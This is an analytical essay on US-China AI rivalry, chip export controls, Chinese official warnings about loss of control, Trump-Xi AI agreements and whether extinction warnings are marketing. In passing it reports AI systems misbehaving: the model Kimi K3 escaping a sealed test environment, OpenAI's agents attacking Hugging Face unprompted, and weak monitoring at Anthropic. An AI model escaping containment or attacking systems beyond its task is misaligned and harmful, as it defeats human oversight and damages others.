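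Some Chinese companies are nevertheless pursuing recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That may not make them any safer, because if each improved AI can speed up further AI research, a company that automates this research to get a better product could build a superintelligence without meaning to.

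Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks China is further along with AI self-improvement than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

Chinese AI companies still have far less money to spend than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. State support is larger, and *The three main doctrines* mentions 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, from the state-owned Bank of China. That sum shows that Beijing thinks AI is important, but it can be lent for factory robots as well as for developing superintelligence.

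Chinese companies have less money, but their best models are close behind the American ones. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, reports that Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot in July, came fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A Chinese model also beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of cybersecurity reasoning. Zhou thinks the gap keeps narrowing. Benchmarks may overstate how good Chinese models are, and rankings can't include models that companies haven't released. But even Amodei, who has commercial and political reasons to emphasise the American lead, thinks it is rarely more than a year.

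Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. This gives rivals the technology for free, which makes more sense for companies that are slightly behind and want customers than for companies seeking permanent dominance. Zhou presents publishing the weights as a challenge to American companies that charge at least several times more for access to closed models. But companies can stop publishing weights at any time, so their openness today is weak evidence of what they would do if they took the lead.

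### What chip controls have done

The Biden administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the policy partly to fear of what China might do if it reached AGI first. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned even the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. The most advanced chipmaking machines remained off limits, and Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes them as China's greatest weakness.

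DeepSeek's chief executive has admitted that the chip controls hurt. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, quoted him as saying that money had never been the problem: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." But according to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls are at least as likely to have pushed Chinese companies to innovate as to have held them back. Both could be right. A company short of chips trains smaller models or trains them more slowly, but it also has more reason to look for efficient methods, which it can keep using when it gets more chips.

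The shortage complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, Chinese companies would be unwise to bet everything on scaling up towards AGI. If so, the controls may be part of the reason China prefers practical uses of AI, and supporters of the controls can reply that China isn't racing because the United States has made it too hard.

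Selling more chips to China will test that reply. If Beijing got plenty of chips and left them with companies that make ordinary products, the claim that a shortage had been holding back a national push for superintelligence would be much harder to believe. If Beijing gathered the chips into a single project, Ó hÉigeartaigh's view would look wrong, or at least out of date. But the United States would learn the answer only after giving up much of its advantage.

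The H200 decision also makes it less clear that Washington is racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues point out. A government that expected the first superintelligence to determine who rules the world probably wouldn't sell its rival the chips to build one. Several of Trump's advisers didn't believe AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, Nvidia's chip sales to Chinese companies help America win.

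Believing in an AI race can help bring one about even if the belief is mistaken, according to a set of Cambridge essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Matthews (2026), in *China is threatening America in the AI race*, treats Chinese competition as serious but warns Washington against convincing Beijing that the struggle is existential. An anecdote offers some support for this concern. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

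### Why Beijing rejected the call to slow down

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many in China saw the proposed slowdown as another attempt to protect the American lead, like the restrictions on chips. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" and thought it was no coincidence that the essay appeared just as the American lead was shrinking. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic.

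The suspicion is reasonable. Suppose Chinese companies are nine months behind at today's pace. If both countries halved their pace, the gap in capability would stay the same, but China would need 18 months to reach the point where the United States is now. Amodei also wants to keep the chip controls, so China would be accepting a limit on its pace while still short of chips.

His plan is somewhat less one-sided than that, because he wants companies in democratic countries to slow down first, by up to the length of their lead, which would give China time to catch up. The danger may also be real even if Anthropic gains from a slowdown. Beijing could have made its own offer, such as a joint limit in return for more chips, but Guo instead disputed the tone of the warnings.

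George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi Jinping sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and won't let Washington set his pace. If Chen is right, Xi wants more than economic growth, but catching up with or even passing the United States is a much more ordinary ambition than permanent rule over everyone else.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, gave another reason for not slowing down. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worried American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". This is a little like Amodei's view that researchers could have learned little from pausing in 2023. But Chinese developers don't have to speed up to encounter such risks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper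 warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a British institute's sealed test environment in August.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say about extinction

Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years when Guo made his remark. The Straits Times and Thorbecke describe the main statements before November 2026.

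| Date | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety framework issued under China's internet regulator | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Second version | This could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence |
| July 2026 | Xi, at a conference in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
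| September 2026 | Third version | AI shows a "self-accelerating trend", and people should watch whether it could exceed human control |

Xi repeated his point to Trump at their summit in September, telling him that "AI must be kept under human control". Xi's words are compatible with a fear of extinction but don't express one. Amodei could have said the same, but so could someone who worried only about chatbots that criticise the Communist Party, because human control can also mean control by the Party.

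*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, was more explicit on 16 November. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) first discusses forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and could even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can deal with such risks alone.

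This is very close to the argument Western proponents make, including the intelligence explosion, misaligned goals and shared danger. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. He also reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. After the second safety framework came out in 2025, an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already mentioned loss-of-control risks that threatened human survival.

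In an earlier article on *Qiushi*'s website, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) accepts much of the warning but still rejects a slowdown. The article discusses the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It cites Hinton's figure of 10% to 20%, this time as the chance that AI gets completely out of control, and LeCun's view that people are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides more with Hinton, but puts much of the blame on America's market-led approach and argues that countries should develop AI and govern it better rather than refuse to develop it.

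Some writers outside government go further. Yu (2026), in *Human Survival Risk and Frontier AI Research*, a column on the Chinese website Sina, calls out-of-control superintelligence one of the most urgent threats to humanity and says safety measures lag far behind. The column relies heavily on Oxford philosophers and on Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, so it mainly shows that the Western argument has reached Chinese readers and adds little independent evidence. Other Chinese scholars doubt that AI will transform much. Jiang Yuhao, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), argues that enormous spending on AI has barely raised productivity outside the technology industry.

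Several leading Chinese scientists share the concern about extreme risks. Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed the public statements of 2023 and 2025. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and issued a joint statement proposing red lines for AI development. One was that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. But scientists who agree about the danger may disagree about how soon it will arrive. Yao, for example, thinks true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Someone who believes that could want strict limits on superintelligence and still see little urgency in slowing down language models.

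### How far official texts reveal policy

*Qiushi*'s warning was deliberate. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The essay also doesn't call for slowing down.

The advice that accompanied the warning is much milder. On the same day, the website published *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), which recommends safety "red lines" and human control but also room for industry to experiment. Since a broad agreement is unlikely soon, it suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these subjects would do little to stop an intelligence explosion. The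 officials behind this advice may think the danger is distant, or that the two governments need to build some trust before discussing anything harder.

Diplomacy probably shaped the texts too, though officials may still have meant what they wrote. The *Qiushi* essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and it criticises countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. If AI threatens everyone and no country can handle it alone, Beijing can more easily argue that Washington should stop isolating China. Regulators also released the third safety framework in English, which Thorbecke takes as a sign that they wanted Western readers.

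American official language is no easier to interpret. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An official in either country who mentions "super intelligence" may therefore now mean an ordinary chatbot.

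Binding rules are better evidence of policy than essays, because companies have to spend money to follow them. In May, China's internet regulator issued guidelines requiring developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents. The guidelines also call for users to keep the final say over agents' decisions. This shows that Beijing takes some loss of control seriously, at least in current products, but not that it expects superintelligence or would slow down at all to avoid it.

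The cautious wording of China's Five-Year Plan is only weak evidence that the government has no secret project to build superintelligence, since it would leave such a project out of the plan. But a project on that scale would be hard to hide completely. It would need a large share of China's scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and its best researchers would probably stop publishing. It would also be suspicious if Chinese companies suddenly stopped releasing model weights, though they might do so for commercial reasons.

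## How American and international policymakers have responded

Politicians rarely address each premise of the argument, but their policies usually show which one they doubt. President Trump dismisses the risk of extinction, so he fears a Chinese victory instead. Senator Bernie Sanders takes the risk seriously enough to want superintelligence banned. Most other governments are between these positions. They say that people must keep control of AI, which implies that people could lose it, but few have agreed to anything that would slow its development.

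### Winning first

The Trump administration set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which doesn't discuss human extinction. The plan aims to speed up innovation, build more data centres and power supply, and get allies to use American AI. Under the plan, federal agencies are to remove rules that hold AI companies back and consider a state's AI laws when awarding some kinds of funding.

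America's AI Action Plan accepts part of the technical case for worry. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes research into how models work internally and how to control them, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It also calls for government experts to test leading models for national security risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. People who fear extinction would want much of the same research, but they would also want companies to wait for the results, which the plan doesn't require.

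Trump said of the AI race in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Thomas Greminger, a diplomat who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes the remark in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

On 10 September, two days after Coxon announced his resignation, reporters asked Trump about the risk of human extinction. Constantin reports that he said he had no concerns about it. He worried that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it didn't win the AI race, and he put its lead over China at about a year, which he said was "considered a lot".

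Three days later, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that the government could introduce guardrails, but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, 2026). By 14 September he was calling the warnings a "sick conspiracy" against AI (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026).

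Trump gave no reason in these remarks for ruling the catastrophe out. If he is right that it won't happen, the rest of his position makes sense, because a country that faces no risk of losing control of AI has little reason to let a rival catch up. But leaders of the companies building the technology disagreed with him. Two days before he spoke in Ireland, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed.

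Trump's estimate of a one-year lead also weakens his case for speed. It is at the top of Amodei's range of six to twelve months. Under Amodei's rule of slowing by no more than the lead, American companies could take up to a year longer without falling behind. Trump wants to keep the whole lead, but someone who thought there was even a small chance of catastrophe might want to use some of it to slow down.

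The companies had also asked the government for help. According to Stanciuc, Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and in July 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. Without an exemption, rivals that agreed to slow down together could face prosecution for collusion, so the government can make a slowdown harder by not acting.

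Trump met Xi in Washington on 24 September and wrote that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026) reports that he had argued the week before that existing law was enough to regulate and prosecute AI companies.

The threat of prosecution can make companies more careful about fraud or hacking, because they expect to still exist when the case goes to trial. It is much weaker protection against losing control of a superintelligence. A catastrophe would already destroy the company, which is the worst any punishment could do, and there might be nobody left to prosecute it. Prosecutors also usually act after the harm is done, whereas proponents want somebody to check a model before a company uses it.

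### Congress and the voters

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and held a briefing in the Senate. He is among the few national politicians whose policy follows from the first three premises, because a ban is the obvious response if companies might build something that escapes control and kills everyone.

Such a ban is difficult to write. Officials would need to identify a superintelligence before anyone builds it, because enforcing the law afterwards could be impossible. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore limits the number of operations used in training, which inspectors can at least estimate. The law would also need to define superintelligence carefully, especially now that Trump has told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". An American ban wouldn't bind Chinese companies,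 which could soon catch up. It could still show Beijing that Washington was serious, but it would do the most good as part of an agreement.

Republicans have shown more interest in testing than in a ban. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. The programme would look for signs of possible loss of control, among other dangers. Legislators can support the bill without accepting that extinction is likely, which makes it easier to win votes for. But a test before release would come too late if a company had already lost control of a model it was using internally.

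Constantin reports that other members of Congress joined the calls for limits on AI in the week of Coxon's resignation. They have little time to act in the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

Many Americans were worried about extinction well before that week. In YouGov polls, 46% in April 2023 and 43% in June 2025 said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. The figures are too close to show a trend, and a person can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction while thinking it very unlikely.

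Polls show clearer majorities on questions about policy. In an October 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of questions warrants some caution. People can also support waiting because they fear for their jobs. A politician could therefore win votes by promising to restrain AI, even from people who don't believe it might kill them.

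The November 2026 midterm elections gave more power to politicians who want restraint. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. But AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is weak evidence that voters acted on a fear of extinction.

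Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. A testing bill like Hawley's would probably have a better chance than a ban. The new majority can also act without the president. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which could make companies hand over evidence about their models. A committee could ask, for instance, for the examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

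### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The US and Chinese governments had begun talking about AI before their leaders met. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said they held their "first dialogue" on the subject during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within those trade talks, but their officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

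Trump and Xi's summit in Washington ended on 25 September. That day, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote that it had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The two governments' versions are nearly identical, as reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

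| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept "AI". Trump uses his term for all AI, so the dialogue may never cover superintelligence in the sense that worries the claim's proponents. The two sides also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

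Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. He noted that neither side had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what it would have to tell the other. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into another American company, so Washington could call it a domestic matter. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have mistaken it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation through the channel could have prevented retaliation.

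A channel like this mainly reduces the risk of war through misunderstanding. It could also help people regain control of an escaped AI, if the country that lost it warned the other early enough for the other to isolate its networks. But the country giving the warning would have to admit to its main rival that it had built something dangerous and couldn't stop it. It might delay the call, particularly if it feared that the rival would bomb its data centres. The published text of the agreement does not require it to report by any deadline.

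A modest agreement can lead to a stronger one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and nine years later they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. US-China talks on AI would have to move much faster if superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect.

Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) doubted that the United States and China would act together. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. This is an example of the fifth premise, since both governments can recognise a shared danger and still care more about getting ahead of each other.

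### What happened in November

Some follow-up took place, but it produced little that either government could be held to. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations with China "at a technical level", but "we don't have anything to announce". He called the subject a work in progress, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more optimistic at a dinner in New York at about the same time. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported him as saying that the two countries had started work on a new round of dialogue and were building a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also hoped that they would share standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks With China at APEC in Shenzhen* (2026). Shared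 tests would be a step towards verification, because neither country can trust the other's promise that its models are safe unless both agree on how to measure safety.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what the minimum would be, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

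The most specific result concerned military use of AI. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover far more, from choosing a target to routing a supply truck. A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

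Even the narrower version goes further than Biden and Xi did in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both countries kept to it, a machine would be less likely to start a war in a crisis. It would do much less about loss of control, because it bars commanders from handing certain decisions to AI, and a misaligned system might act without being given the decision. OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a rule that people must approve attacks wouldn't have stopped them.

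On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the military agreement. He said American companies needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

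### The United Nations and Europe

International bodies acknowledged the risk before Washington's current leaders did. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They wrote that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and mentioned problems in controlling systems and aligning them with human intent. The declaration said countries could best address such risks by cooperating, but it set no limits on what anyone could build.

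The UN General Assembly has since created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Greminger calls international efforts so far "mostly disjointed and reactive". He supports a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which countries would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and how to respond together in an emergency. He thinks this is possible because rivals have cooperated before when it served them, for example to protect the ozone layer. But governments could measure the damage to the ozone layer, and industry could replace the chemicals responsible at a tolerable cost. Governments disagree about whether the danger from AI exists, and avoiding it might mean giving up the most valuable technology they have.

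On 23 September 2026, during Xi's visit to the United States, industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The group included the heads of both the company whose agents had carried out the July attack and the company they had attacked. The Security Council can impose obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it can't impose a limit on AI that either of them rejects.

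Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the call on 23 November. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do nearly all the persuading. The secretary-general can't require governments to take part, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days before the call.

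The European Commission also called for global rules shortly before the Washington summit, according to Constantin. The EU's own AI Act of 2024 already puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

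These rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so the EU has some influence over a race it isn't leading. But they don't ban superintelligence or limit the speed of progress. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, and gives the Commission much less power over a model that a company in California uses only for its own research. Proponents who fear recursive self-improvement worry most about that kind of use.

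On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a voluntary agreement called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

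The missing signatures do little harm for now, because the promises are loose enough that the signatories should be able to keep them without giving up much. A stricter agreement would require them to give up more, so they would have a stronger reason to insist that Google, Meta and the Chinese companies join first.

### What leaders have committed to do

Trump's words and policies are largely consistent. He says extinction won't happen, and he has declined to restrain the companies that fear it. The gap between words and policies is wider for leaders who say that AI must stay under human control. Xi has said so repeatedly, and in its guidelines for AI agents, China asks developers to detect and block some kinds of bad behaviour. But neither those guidelines nor anything Xi and Trump announced in September or November would stop a company in either country from training a more capable model.

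One explanation is that these leaders don't really believe the warnings, or think the danger is decades away. Another is that they believe the warnings but expect the other side to cheat, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from outside.

Rubio said in November that China would always act in its own interest and the United States in its own. Self-interest could still lead them to an agreement if the fifth premise is right, because avoiding a catastrophe that would kill Americans and Chinese alike is in both countries' interest.

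A government that was worried but distrustful could start with measures that don't depend on its rival's honesty. It could fund research into verification, as in RAND's strategy, and require independent tests of models used inside its own companies. It could also settle what counts as an incident and how quickly each side must report one. That would sacrifice almost nothing compared with a halt, and officials could do it before Trump and Xi meet in Miami.

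## Whether the warnings are marketing or a distraction

Many critics object to the people who give the warnings, or to the effects of the warnings, rather than to the argument about superintelligence. They say AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, or to get regulations that smaller rivals can't afford. They also say the talk draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, and speeds up the race it is supposed to prevent. All of this could be true and superintelligence could still kill everyone. But the charges matter because most people can't check the technical argument and have to decide whom to trust.

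### Extinction as advertising

Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) borrows the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company that says its product could end the world is also saying it is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026) makes the same point more lightly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

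Neither Seymour nor Serazio, a professor of communication, accuses the researchers of lying. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, is harsher and calls such predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism".

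The timing looked suspicious because Coxon and Hubinger posted about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the share sale raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The price closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

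The warnings didn't scare investors away, but it is much harder to show that they attracted any. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and investors would have noticed that growth even if nobody at Anthropic had ever mentioned extinction.

If extinction sold AI, companies would presumably use it in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages on risks of all kinds in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic also warns that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. But companies list many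 risks in prospectuses partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

In 2024, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the complaint as evidence against the idea that companies use talk of extinction to steer public debate. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute.

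The charge that the warnings are marketing is weakest against people who don't sell AI. Coxon gave up his job, and Phoenix quotes a TechCrunch editor who thought this set him apart from executives who talk about the same risks. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Ball (2026) replies in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has "groomed" the public for years to accept its story, and now seems to believe it too. That might explain Coxon's views, since he had spent three years at AI companies, but not Bostrom's, since his book came out before OpenAI existed.

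People outside the AI companies can also have an interest in warning of extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that those who warn of doom are "fabulous" at getting publicity and have raised perhaps a billion dollars. A safety group that depends on donations from frightened people has a reason to keep them frightened. But its interest differs from Anthropic's, so no single motive explains why both give the same warning.

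### When a motive matters

An AI company may have a financial reason to warn that AI could cause human extinction, but that doesn't affect whether the warning is true. Readers can judge for themselves any evidence the company shows them, but when it offers only its own judgment, they are relying on its word and should take its financial interest into account.

Suppose she first thinks there is a 5% chance that the wiring is dangerous. An independent electrician would warn her nine times out of ten if it were dangerous and, mistakenly, three times out of ten if it weren't. His warning should raise her estimate to about 14%. A warning from a salesman who would give it nine times out of ten in either case should leave her estimate at 5%. Discovering a motive can therefore cancel what a warning added, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Critics who show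 that AI companies profit from the warnings still need a separate argument that the warnings are wrong.

A person can also be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but sees less reason to trust their judgement about the world outside their field, including how wars work. Ball quotes a similar complaint from the linguist Emily Bender about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Marcus and Bender have a point, because people don't learn from training language models whether a pandemic could reach every isolated community.

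A company's motives should lower trust most when it asks people to accept a number or an impression they can't check. They matter less for the July attack on Hugging Face, because outside investigators examined the agents' records. Companies also have a financial reason to reassure people. When Amodei writes that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks, he is defending his own company's product, so that claim deserves at least as much suspicion as Hubinger's 10%. Shultz (2026) calls the claim "patently untrue" in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

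### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Safety rules can have this effect because complying with them doesn't cost less for a smaller company. An audit that cost $10 million a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic, but it could close a start-up with a budget of $20 million. Developers of open models couldn't obey a rule that required them to be able to shut a model down, because they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

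In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics in 2023 had often complained instead that the warnings hindered regulation. An editorial in Nature, as summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, said doomsday talk weakened calls for regulation and let a few technology executives dominate the discussion. The same warnings can't both weaken regulation and produce too much of it, but each complaint could be right about a different company.

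OpenAI's record fits the Nature complaint better. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and suggested sparing small companies and open-source projects. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, and in 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company that wanted strict rules to keep rivals out would have welcomed some of these proposals. OpenAI seems to have wanted credit for taking the danger seriously without accepting many limits on itself.

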